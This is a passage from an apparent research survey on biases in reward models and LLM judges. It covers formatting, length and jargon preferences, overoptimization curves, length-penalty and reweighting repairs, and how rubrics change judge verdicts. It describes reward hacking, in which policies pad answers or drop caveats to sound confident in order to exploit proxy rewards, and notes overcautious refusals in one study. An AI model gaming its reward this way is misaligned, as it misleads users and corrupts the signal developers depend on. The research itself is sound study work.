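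A very small amount of data can create a formatting bias. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every answer with bold text or lists from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose the version with a list 51% of the time. They then added pairs in which an answer with a list beat a copy without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, or about one pair in 700, the rate rose to 71.5%, and at 0.7% it was 77.5%. The same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the rate for bold from 57.5% to 88%. These pairs have such a large effect because the two answers differ only in formatting. The ties that Moya and colleagues propose use the same property to reduce bias.

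### Flattery, enthusiasm and jargon

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with the user. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who cite earlier work by Sharma and colleagues, suggest that reward models may learn it from labelers who preferred agreeable answers. To test for it, they generated 100 questions that state an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For each question, GPT-4o wrote one answer that mildly validated the user's view and one that did not.

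People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. In the same study, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted as judges, chose it in roughly 75–85% of pairs. On this evidence, scalar reward models were no more susceptible to mild flattery than people were. But they were not much better than chance at predicting which version people would prefer in a given pair. They disagreed with the human majority on 41% of pairs, and random choices would disagree on 50%.

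Cheerful wording had no consistent effect. In the tests by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, all three trained reward models in the table favored answers without exclamation marks, and only one of them, FsfairX, favored openings such as "Sure". GPT-4 Turbo strongly favored both exclamation marks and such openings.

Of these edits, adding jargon comes closest to changing how confident an answer sounds, since it can give an impression of expertise, but none of them changes it directly. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* scored the version with more jargon higher in 47.5% of pairs, while people chose it in 20.9%. The models also favored vague answers, which touched on many aspects of a topic without explaining any, in about 61% of pairs. Human raters chose vague answers far less often, but the raters for this comparison were three of the paper's authors, because the questions required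 expertise in language technology. They knew what the study was testing, so this comparison is weaker than the others.

### Copied from raters or amplified

A reward model that favors lists as often as readers do has learned a real preference. If it favors padding that readers reject, its training has added or strengthened a bias. The matched edits by Bharadwaj and colleagues help tell these cases apart.

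| Feature | Human majority chooses it | Reward models score it higher | Likely source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure, such as lists | About as often as the models | 89.5% | Copied |
| Mild flattery | About 50% | Slightly less often | Similar rate, but often on different pairs |
| Extra length | 33.7% | 60.1% | Amplified |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% | Amplified |
| Vagueness | Far less often than the models | About 61% | Amplified |

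The researchers looked for the source of the biases in 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data. Answers structured as lists beat answers that weren't 65.5% of the time, and answers with jargon beat answers without it 54.4% of the time, even though people usually rejected jargon in the matched edits. Jargon may have appeared more often in knowledgeable answers, which won for their content. A reward model trained on such data can give weight to jargon itself, as the analysis by Moya and colleagues predicts.

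Averaged across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being chosen was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people judging the same pairs, so the models tended to favor features that people slightly disfavored.

The people who voted on the edited answers did not label the training data, so "amplified" here means stronger than in people other than the labelers. With about 100 pairs per feature, each percentage has a margin of error of up to ten points either way. That error alone cannot explain the gaps of 26 and 27 points for length and jargon.

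### When length and structure help readers

Length and structure are often useful, so a reward model that did not account for either would be a poor guide to what readers need. A longer answer can include a warning that a shorter one omits, and numbered steps are easier to follow than a dense paragraph.

Human votes on matched edits partly address this objection, because they show whether readers preferred the longer or more structured version of the same answer. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, readers mostly voted against the longer version but favored the more structured one. This suggests that the 50% standard in *From Lists to Emojis* is too strict for lists. Removing the list format from an answer can also leave awkward text, which a good reward model should score lower.

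The researchers told GPT-4o to make answers longer and change nothing else, so the results mostly concern padding and don't show whether useful elaboration deserves a higher score. The content didn't always stay fixed, though. In one of their examples, the longer version of an answer about exercise adds a recommendation to do at least 30 minutes a day. The votes also show what readers liked, not whether they understood the answer or got good advice.

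Zhang, Xiong and colleagues argue that a policy can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. Even if readers usually like lists, a reward model that favors them might train a policy to use one when a user needs a short reply or an explanation in prose.

### Correct answers against attractive wrong ones

Factual errors take most of the taste out of the comparison. RM-Bench, which *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes as testing sensitivity to subtle changes in content and resistance to style, has pairs at three levels of difficulty. In its Easy pairs, the better answer also has the more attractive style. In its Hard pairs, the worse answer does. Shinoda and colleagues report these accuracies, where guessing would score 50%:

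| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRM, 2B | 86.7% | 71.5% | 45.7% |
| FsfairX | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% |
| INF, 70B | 92.8% | 79.7% | 52.4% |

INF showed almost no length bias on RewardBench but did little better than guessing on RM-Bench's Hard pairs. A modest bonus for style could explain both results. If the correct answer leads by 2 points on content, a style bonus of 0.5 for the other answer doesn't change which one scores higher, but it does if the lead is only 0.3. Small leads are probably common in RM-Bench because its answers differ subtly in content. They are probably common in training too, because GRPO compares answers that the same policy wrote to the same prompt.

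*Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) introduced PreferenceHack, a benchmark that tests style cues one at a time. Each pair contains a correct answer and an incorrect one that GPT-4o-mini has lengthened, put into a structured format or given a more positive tone, without correcting its errors. Each version of the test has 920 pairs. The models below are prompted judges rather than scalar reward models, and the figures show how often they chose the correct answer.

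| Judge | Longer wrong answer | Structured wrong answer | Positive wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.9% | 48.0% | 92.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.4% | 41.6% | 88.7% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 14.5% | 44.9% | 59.2% |

GPT-4o chose the longer wrong answer 96% of the time. Its 92% accuracy in the positive-tone test suggests that it could usually recognize the correct answer, so length probably misled it. Some of the added text may also have been true and useful, which would make the wrong answer better in some respects. Giving Qwen eight labeled examples raised its accuracy on the length test only to 8.7%.

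A reward model trained on correctness labels may still fail to check whether an answer fits the question. *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) studied reward models for mathematics that learn from correct and incorrect solutions instead of preferences. When one of these models picked the best of 16 solutions, accuracy averaged 66.5% across four benchmarks. With the question removed from the model's input, accuracy was 66.1%, still above the 64.4% achieved without selection. A worked solution often restates much of the problem, which may explain part of this result. Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores sharply, so the models did use the question when it was present.

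Newer benchmarks are harder but don't necessarily test style. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a reward model can pick the one correct answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The leading model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% across six domains, and INF averaged 76.5%. None of the domains isolates length or formatting, so these averages don't show whether the leading model would do better than INF on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench.

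The closest domain, Ties, includes questions with several correct answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. A reward model does well there if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and keeps the gap between the two groups larger than the spread among the correct answers. A strong arbitrary preference for one correct answer over another would lower the model's result, but the domain doesn't test whether padding or bold text creates such a preference.

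Most of these tests record only which answer wins, so their win rates count a narrow lead and a wide one as the same failure. The size of the lead matters in training, however. FsfairX scored the invented autumn hormone only 0.016 higher than the true explanation. Under the training objective described earlier, with β = 0.1, that lead would shift even odds to only about 54 to 46, whereas a lead of 0.5 would make the favored answer nearly certain.

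## Training against scalar reward models, and attempts to repair them

A reward model's preference for longer or more heavily formatted answers does harm only if a policy learns to exploit it. Researchers measure this exploitation by optimizing a policy against a reward model and tracking both the reward score and a separate estimate of answer quality.

### The score keeps rising after quality has peaked

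Tracking true quality throughout a training run would take an enormous number of human labels. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the humans with a "gold" reward model, a 6-billion-parameter model from the InstructGPT project. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels and optimized policies against them. They treated the gold score as true quality, so they could measure true quality at any point.

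They optimized with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Both ways, the gold score rose at first and then fell as the proxy score continued to climb. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b are constants fitted to each set-up, the gold score followed these curves:

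best-of-n: gold score = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (a − b × log d)

Under the first formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

Larger reward models and more comparisons gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance from the starting policy as a smaller one's. In these runs, the usual KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early and did not raise the gold score at any given distance. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

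Simple random error in the proxy can't explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance, selecting answers for higher proxy scores would raise the gold score by half a point for each proxy point gained. The gold score would rise more slowly than the proxy score but never fall. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise has some other distribution or the proxy's errors are of a different kind. A feature such as length could cause a fall like this if it increased with quality only up to a point and training pushed it past that point.

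Later studies found that similar formulas fit newer set-ups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the analysis to DPO and related methods, measuring quality by how often GPT-4 judged the model's answer better. The reinforcement learning formula fit these win rates well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. Their formula also accounts for the amount of preference data used to train the proxy, and it explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

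All these experiments use a gold model in place of human judges. If that model gives padded responses higher scores, true quality could peak earlier than the curves suggest.

### How much of the gain was length

Gold-model experiments show that policies exploit a proxy's errors, but they don't show which features of the answers the policies use to do it. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied one feature, length, in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B models on three preference datasets using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then the standard reinforcement learning algorithm.

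To separate the effect of length from everything else, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide (a token is a word or part of a word) and compared the starting and trained models within each bin. If training had improved the answers in ways the reward model could detect, scores should have risen among answers of similar length. They also trained policies without a reward model, rewarding answers only for how close they came to a target length longer than the starting model's average.

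| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of preferences | Human labelers | Stack Exchange upvotes | A language model |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
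| Win rate when picking the longest of 8 answers | 48% | 57% | 52% |

On WebGPT, the only dataset with labels from hired human raters, nearly all the reward gain came from longer answers, and only 2% was not due to length. The 2% figure is rough because few answers after training were as short as the original ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept answers closer to their original length, the share not due to length was 15%. The Stack model may have relied less on length because its answers were already close to the maximum length.

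The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one. The win rates come from prompted language models used in place of human judges, and such models can favor length. But on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than the length-only policy (141 tokens against 118) and won less often, so the judgments didn't depend on length alone. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty made the policy lengthen its answers with descriptive content instead of repetition. Without the penalty, the length-only policy's win rate on RLCD fell from 64% to 51%.

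The researchers traced the problem to the reward models. The models gave the two answers in most training pairs nearly equal scores. When they were confident, even when wrong, they mostly favored the longer answer. A few easy pairs in which length could explain the preference seem to have shaped the score more than the many harder pairs.

These reward models were weak by current standards. The WebGPT model matched labelers' preferences on only 61.5% of pairs, so the finding that length accounts for most of the reward gain may not hold for stronger models.

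### Penalizing length and balancing the data

A developer might correct a scalar reward model's known bias toward length rather than switch to rubrics. The simplest correction subtracts points for length. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, the reward did not rise during training on two of the three datasets. On RLCD, the penalty cut the average answer from 94 tokens to 72, but the new policy won only 44% of comparisons with the uncorrected one. They also tried strengthening the KL penalty, omitting long answers from the updates, and rescaling the reward. These changes usually made answers shorter than ordinary PPO did, but still longer than the starting model's, and none produced a policy that the judges preferred.

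Changing the preference data worked better on Stack. The researchers discarded pairs until longer answers won and lost equally often at each difference in length, which removed most of the correlation between length and score. The resulting policy wrote 148 tokens on average, fewer than before training, and won 57% of comparisons with the uncorrected policy. On RLCD, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62, and on WebGPT the reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, close to chance. Moya and colleagues' analysis predicts that comparisons that break the link between length and quality should help, but the WebGPT result shows that they may also leave a reward model with little else to learn from.

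*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found that a length penalty did not relieve overoptimization in DPO either, and might even make it worse, though it did change the tradeoff between win rate and distance from the starting model.

### Separate heads and ensembles

Later methods try to remove the influence of length without losing useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 30 works on such repairs. ODIN (2024), one of the best known, gives the reward model two output layers, or heads. Training pushes one head's score to correlate with length and the other's not to. The developer then discards the length head and trains the policy on the other head's score. That score had almost no correlation with length and kept most of its accuracy. Policies trained on it also scored higher than ordinary ones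 at the same answer length.

Two other groups failed to reproduce ODIN's advantage. In one test, judges preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the unrepaired policy in 31%. In the other, the ODIN policy clearly lost, but it was also worse than the model it started from, so the training run may have failed.

Discarding the length head treats all length as padding, although some questions need long answers. Bu and colleagues (2025) kept the head and trained the model to set its weight for each prompt. Judges preferred the resulting policy to the unrepaired one, 37% to 28%, and its answers were shorter. They also found that methods that suppress length equally on every prompt more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

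Shen and colleagues, whose correlation test appears above, added a second, smaller model to learn the length bias. Both models are trained together on the preferences, but only the main one supplies the reward when the policy is trained. Human judges preferred the resulting policy to one trained with the unrepaired reward model, giving it a score of 57% with ties counted as half, and its answers were shorter.

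An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models, so an answer that only one of them overrates gains less. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that a judge rated policies chosen with an ensemble significantly better than those chosen with a single reward model. But the ensemble could not remove errors that its members shared, such as a preference for longer summaries. Members are likely to share errors when they learn from the same comparisons.

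### Adding and reweighting training pairs

Another family of repairs adds artificial comparisons to the reward model's training data. Singhal and colleagues tried an early version that ranked an answer to the right question, even one labelers had rejected, above a preferred answer to a different question. The extra pairs trained the reward model to penalize off-topic answers, even polished ones. They also cut the correlation between reward and length on WebGPT from 0.72 to 0.35 with no loss of accuracy. The resulting policies did better than the uncorrected ones on Stack, worse on RLCD and about the same on WebGPT.

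Newer versions report larger gains. For Crome, a language model writes what the developers call causal rubrics, the attributes that ought to determine an answer's quality. The developers use these to generate new training pairs, and nobody has to list the surface cues beforehand. The rubrics affect the reward model only through its data, much as written principles do in Constitutional AI, and the finished model still returns a single score.

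Lamparth and colleagues collected the reported win rates on AlpacaEval after a statistical adjustment for answer length:

| Repair | Extra training pairs | Unrepaired | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM (2025) | Answers shuffled between prompts | 33.5% | 52.5% |
| Kim and colleagues (2026) | Counterfactual versions of answers | 19.0% | 37.2% |
| Crome | Pairs generated from causal rubrics | 52.4% | 59.9% |

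The rows start from different policies, so they don't show which repair is best. Each result comes from a single starting policy, with no estimate of variation between runs. The accuracy of RRM's reward model on RewardBench's reasoning questions also fell from 94.6% to 90.6%.

A developer can also reweight the existing comparisons. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang and colleagues estimate how giving more weight to each training comparison would change a reward model's errors on the Easy and Hard pairs of RM-Bench. They then solve for the weights that should make the model better on Hard pairs and worse on Easy ones, and retrain it with them.

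| Model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 66.9% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 66.4% | 76.0% |
| Reweighted by difficulty and topic | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 68.6% | 73.1% |

The first reweighted model gained as much accuracy on Hard pairs as it lost on Easy ones. Removing a style bonus should have this effect, because a reward model unaffected by style would score about the same on Easy, Normal and Hard pairs. By that standard, the repair removed much of the bias, but Hard accuracy was still 12.5 points below Normal. The reweighting targets came from RM-Bench, so RewardBench 2 is the fairer test, and both versions lost accuracy there.

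One advantage of the method is that researchers can inspect the weights. Wang and colleagues traced a drop in accuracy on one group of safety questions to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause by experiment. Weights computed on a 9-billion-parameter model also worked on 2-billion and 27-billion-parameter models from the same family.

### Repairs that come with a guarantee

Most of these methods are supported only by experiments. In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) study when a repair is possible in principle. They assume that each prompt and answer is generated by hidden variables, some of which are tied to a surface cue such as length while the others are independent of it. They prove that a model can recover the independent variables as a group if the cue is known and varies enough in the data. A reward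 model trained only on those variables would not respond to changes in the cue.

When the cue is unknown, Ng and colleagues use disagreement between labelers. Suppose every labeler's judgments depend on all the variables that matter, and no irrelevant variable influences every labeler. Then the reward should depend on exactly the variables the labelers share. A model can recover this shared part under further assumptions, including that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of the variables. But if every labeler favors confident prose, the data can't be used to separate confidence from quality. Ng and colleagues report that, in experiments where the cue was known, their method made reward models more robust on synthetic and real text.

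The repair that offers a guarantee for a known cue can also discard useful information about quality. If longer answers tend to be more complete, completeness is not independent of length, so the repair discards it too.

### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

A repair can correct the bias toward length and still leave the policy worse. This can happen through what Lamparth and colleagues call reward bias substitution, in which training shifts from the cue the developer penalized to another that the reward model also favors.

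They tested this using GRPO on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B as the reward model. From each answer's score they subtracted a penalty:

reward = reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

With λ = 8, an extra 50 tokens lowered the score by 4 points. They trained for 600 steps with λ at 0, 4 and 8, using four random seeds for each value. They then tested the policies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, a set of factual questions without answer options. On TriviaQA, the policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

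| | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

Confidence and accuracy changed only when training included the penalty, so the penalty caused the change. At λ = 8, the policy was wrong far more often on TriviaQA, and its confidence rose slightly. A developer who checked only answer length and MMLU would have judged the training a success. Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy changed its answer when a user objected, showed no significant change.

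The researchers explain the change by pointing out that hedging adds words. Earlier studies found that reward models score confident answers above hedged ones, sometimes even when the hedged answer is correct. A length penalty gives the policy a second incentive to drop caveats. This is plausible, but the researchers did not test directly whether the reward model's bias toward confident answers drove the change.

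The figures also suggest that the gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew mainly because accuracy fell. The gap widened from 24 to 43 points, and the fall in accuracy accounts for 15 of those 19 points. It is less clear why a policy that sounds more confident should also answer fewer factual questions correctly. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

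This set-up also had little length bias to repair. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by only 6%, compared with 130% in the WebGPT experiment, although a cap of 256 tokens left less room for growth. The milder penalty brought length back to about its original level, and its effects on accuracy and confidence were not statistically significant. The clear harm appeared when the penalty pushed answers well below their original length. The experiment is therefore better evidence against a heavy penalty than against length penalties in general. It covers only one policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

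Miao and colleagues (2025) provide further evidence from a similar length penalty, which they used with three other policies and a different reward model. The win rate still declined late in training, and the remaining fault they identified was overcautious refusals, which a length penalty does not discourage.

### Why a fixed test set can't confirm a repair

Lamparth and colleagues classify the outcomes of a repair by comparing a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the unrepaired reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any surface cue changed other than the one the repair targeted.

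| True quality | Other surface cues stay the same | Another surface cue changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful repair | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The outcome of repairing a scalar reward model can depend on the data used to design the repair, for example on whether people or language models labeled the data.

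Developers usually check a repaired reward model on a fixed set of answers, such as RewardBench or RM-Bench. The researchers prove that even if the true quality of every test answer is known, no score computed on such a set can reliably distinguish a successful repair from a contaminated success, a harmful substitution or an overcorrection.

Their proof constructs four situations with the same test answers, reward model and repair, and therefore the same test scores. Every answer has a length, a second surface cue and a quality, and the reward model adds the three together. The repair removes length from the sum. The situations differ only in how the length of the starting policy's answers relates to their other features.

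Under the training objective described earlier, rewarding length also brings along whatever tends to accompany length in the policy's own answers. Removing the reward for length reverses this. With all features on a common scale and β as the strength of the KL penalty:

change in quality = −(correlation of length with quality) / β

change in the other cue = −(correlation of length with that cue) / β

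When β = 1, the repair raises quality by 0.5 if the policy's longer answers tend to be worse (a correlation of −0.5), and lowers it by 0.5 if they tend to be better (a correlation of 0.5). The second equation works the same way and fits the account of hedging. If longer answers sound less confident, removing the reward for length makes the policy sound more confident.

"Substitution" here means any change in another cue, including a decrease. In the proof's example of harmful substitution, the second cue becomes weaker. Reversing the sign of one correlation makes it stronger instead, again with no difference in the test results, so the conclusion doesn't depend on whether the second cue weakens or strengthens.

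Tests that record only which answer wins also miss changes in the scale of a reward model's scores. Halving all the scores leaves the rankings unchanged but affects training in the same way as doubling the KL penalty. A repair that shrinks the scores can therefore make a policy look less biased just because the policy has moved less from its starting point.

The theorem shows that a fixed test can mislead, but it doesn't establish how often this happens. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models of varying quality and optimized policies against each. RewardBench accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.75 with results from best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with results from PPO. A high test score is therefore some evidence that a reward model is good, but it is too weak to establish that a particular repair worked.

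Lamparth and colleagues looked for the problem in published methods by retesting two repairs that adjust an already trained reward model. Huang and colleagues (2025) fit a curve of score against answer length and subtract it from the score. Fein and colleagues (2026) find a direction in the model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones and remove it. In the retest, each of five reward models chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt, with and without repair.

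Subtracting the curve cut the average absolute correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all AlpacaEval prompts were pooled. But choosing the best answer means comparing answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For three of the five reward models, longer answers tended to score higher before the repair and lower after it. The answers chosen after the repair won slightly more often than the original choices for two reward models and slightly less often for two others, with every difference under 2 points. On GSM8K, a set of math problems, one model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

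Removing the activation direction worked better, and improved the chosen answers for four of the five reward models. Three of the researchers who ran this comparison had also helped develop that method.

### What the 30 repair papers measured

In their survey, Lamparth and colleagues found no paper that reported enough to confirm a successful repair. Five of the 30 papers showed quality falling in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of them comes from the retest above. Another twelve reported better policies but didn't specify and track other surface cues. The remaining thirteen didn't isolate the repair's effect on the policy's quality. None of the 30 measured how confident the trained policies sounded.

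These counts are better evidence of how researchers test repairs than of whether the repairs work. The twelve papers that report better policies may well describe real improvements, some of them large. But they don't establish whether an unmeasured cue got worse, or whether the judge that scored the improvement has the same biases as the reward model.

Lamparth and colleagues say developers should test a repair on the answers that optimization produces. A developer should use the repaired reward model for best-of-n sampling or a short training run, and repeat this with at least two starting models from different families. The developer should report changes in quality, length, confidence and sycophancy, and how much the repair changed the spread of scores. The judge of quality should not work from the same specification as the reward. Lamparth and colleagues prove that knowing the true changes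 in quality and in every relevant cue is enough to classify a repair, but this follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. In practice, developers can only estimate these changes, and a clean result covers only the cues they measured.

Their framework applies to any reward that ends up as a single number, explicitly including rubric scores, although their experiments use only scalar reward models. Adding "the answer is concise" to a rubric to stop padding is the same kind of repair as a length penalty. If the judge also gives credit for sounding certain, a policy can meet the new criterion by cutting its caveats.

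## Judging experiments: how a rubric changes what the judge checks

Adding "the answer is concise" to a rubric reduces padding only if the new criterion changes how the judge responds to padding. Researchers can test this by having the judge evaluate the same answers under different instructions. Behaviorally, a judge attends to a feature if changing that feature changes the verdict. The judge's written explanation is weaker evidence, because it can mention a criterion that didn't affect the verdict.

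A rubric gives the judge criteria to check. Often the judgment is also split into a verdict on each criterion, and an aggregation rule combines the verdicts. Experiments that compare judging with and without a rubric usually change all three at once.

### The same reports under different instructions

Asgari, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics Carry the Standard*, varied them separately. They invented 12 cloud-computing systems, each with an inventory of its settings and two planted security problems. For each system, they included two correct security reports and four flawed ones. One flawed report misses a problem, one invents a problem, one places a problem on the wrong resource, and one overstates the harm. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 judged the 24 correct and 48 flawed reports by comparing them with the inventories.

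When asked for a single pass-or-fail verdict without any criteria, all three judges passed every correct report. But Sonnet also passed every report that missed a planted problem, while Haiku passed 83% of them and Opus 75%. Omissions did not change Sonnet's verdicts, even though the inventory it read listed everything the report should have covered.

The researchers then wrote six yes-or-no checks for each system, and a report passed only if every answer was yes. They also had Claude Opus write 12 checks per system. Sonnet judged the reports under both rubrics, each presented in three ways.

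| Instructions | Correct reports passed | Flawed reports caught |
|---|---|---|
| Six hand-written checks, answered separately | 95.8% | 100% |
| The same six as one paragraph, with one verdict | 97.9% | 100% |
| The same six, each scored from 1 to 5 | 95.8% | 100% |
| Twelve model-written checks, answered separately | 4.2% | 100% |
| The same twelve as one paragraph, with one verdict | 4.2% | 100% |
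| The same twelve, each scored from 1 to 5 | 8.3% | 100% |

The hand-written checks worked because of their content, as they did just as well when Sonnet gave a single verdict. The model-written checks failed almost every correct report because they required things the task had not asked for, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Whichever of the three models was the judge, the hand-written checks passed 96–100% of correct reports and the model-written ones 0–4%.

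The judge caught 52% of flawed reports with two of the six hand-written checks, 74% with four and 100% with all six. The share of correct reports that passed did not change.

However, the person who wrote the six checks knew the planted scenario, so the perfect catch rate shows what a rubric can do when its author knows what to look for, not what to expect from a typical one. A larger version of the test added 12 reports that each left out a real security problem the rubric's author had not anticipated, and the hand-written checks caught none of the 12.

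Asgari and colleagues also showed Opus 36 reports labeled pass or fail and had it revise a model-written rubric. The revised rubric included a check for whether the report mentions "every other real weakness in the inventory", and it caught all 12 unanticipated omissions. We would expect this result if omitted qualities are the main problem, although nobody trained a policy on these rubrics.

The judges all come from one model family, and the sample of correct reports is small. The gap between 4% and 96% is far too large to be due to chance, but differences of a few points between rows of the table mean little.

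### How the combining rule changes the result

Splitting mattered more in the same researchers' test on RAGTruth, a dataset of answers and summaries that language models wrote from source documents. Human annotators had marked any claims that the sources didn't support. Opus wrote ten general checks for faithfulness, in order of importance, and Sonnet applied the first three, the first six or all ten. An answer had to pass every check that Sonnet applied.

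| Instructions | Faithful answers passed | Unfaithful answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| One verdict, no checks | 80.6% | 88.1% |
| Three checks | 77.5% | 92.5% |
| Six checks | 55.6% | 96.2% |
| Ten checks | 41.2% | 95.0% |

Going from three checks to ten lowered the pass rate for faithful answers by 36 percentage points and raised the rejection rate for unfaithful ones by only 2.5. When Sonnet read the same ten checks as one paragraph and gave a single verdict, it passed 75% of the faithful answers.

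One check ruled out any inference or generalization beyond what the source directly supports. It failed more than half of the faithful answers to questions, because combining several passages into an answer takes some light inference, which the annotators had accepted. A judge giving one overall verdict could treat a borderline inference as minor, but here it was enough to fail the answer because every check had to pass.

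Small errors also add up under this rule. If each of k checks wrongly fails a good answer with probability e, and the errors are independent, then:

chance that a good answer passes = (1 − e)^k

If an answer must pass ten checks, and each check is independently wrong 5% of the time, only 0.95^10, or about 60%, of good answers pass. Averaging the same verdicts with equal weights would give good answers a mean reward of 0.95.

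For one model-written rubric in the security test, Asgari and colleagues kept the verdicts on individual checks and changed only the passing rule, so that a report could fail one check and still pass. The share of correct reports that passed rose from 5.6% to 69.4%. Three rounds of rewording the checks had left it at 5.6%. But the looser rule also lets through any flaw that only one check catches.

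An overly strict rule can also leave reinforcement learning with little training signal. If a good answer has a 4% chance of passing, about half of all groups of 16 good answers will have no passes, and GRPO learns nothing from those groups.

### Judging item by item

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the American research organization RAND, tested five ways of applying a rubric on four sets of answers with expert scores. Because all five methods used a rubric, the results don't show whether a judge does better with one than without.

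The simplest method gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score. The list-of-items method made a separate call for each item, recorded a yes or no, and added up the results. The table shows the average distance from the experts' score, as a percentage of the scale, so lower is better.

| Judge | Biology questions, whole rubric | Biology questions, item by item | DNA-ordering tasks, whole rubric | DNA-ordering tasks, item by item |
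|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

Splitting the rubric helped the three smaller models on the biology questions, whose rubrics had up to 22 items. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models struggle with many criteria in one prompt. The two larger models did slightly better with the whole rubric, as did all five models on the DNA-ordering tasks. Most of the differences are within the margin of error. The clearest exception is Haiku's improvement on the biology questions. All five models date from 2024 or 2025, so small judges may handle long rubrics better now.

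In another method, criteria decomposition, a model turned the rubric into a tree of weighted subcriteria. This raised GPT-4.1's error from 9.8% to 23.5% on HarmBench, a test of whether chatbots comply with harmful requests. Splitting the rubric may not have caused the increase, because the model that split it also rewrote the criteria, and the researchers fitted the weights to artificial data.

Results from a third method support that suspicion. A model rewrote the rubric to be clearer and more detailed, and the judge still gave a single overall score. On HarmBench, GPT-4.1's error rose to 43.6%. Three of the other four judges had nearly the same error with the rewritten rubric, which suggests that the new wording determined the scores almost regardless of which model applied it. On student essays, the same kind of rewriting barely changed GPT-4.1's error, which went from 13.4% to 13.1%.

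### Why some rubrics make judges worse

Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) found in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* that a bad rubric can be worse than none. They tested GPT-4o as a judge on 350 difficult pairs from JudgeBench, which covers subjects such as math and coding, and on about 10,200 human preferences from the PPE collection.

| Rubric | JudgeBench accuracy | PPE accuracy |
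|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 67.1% |
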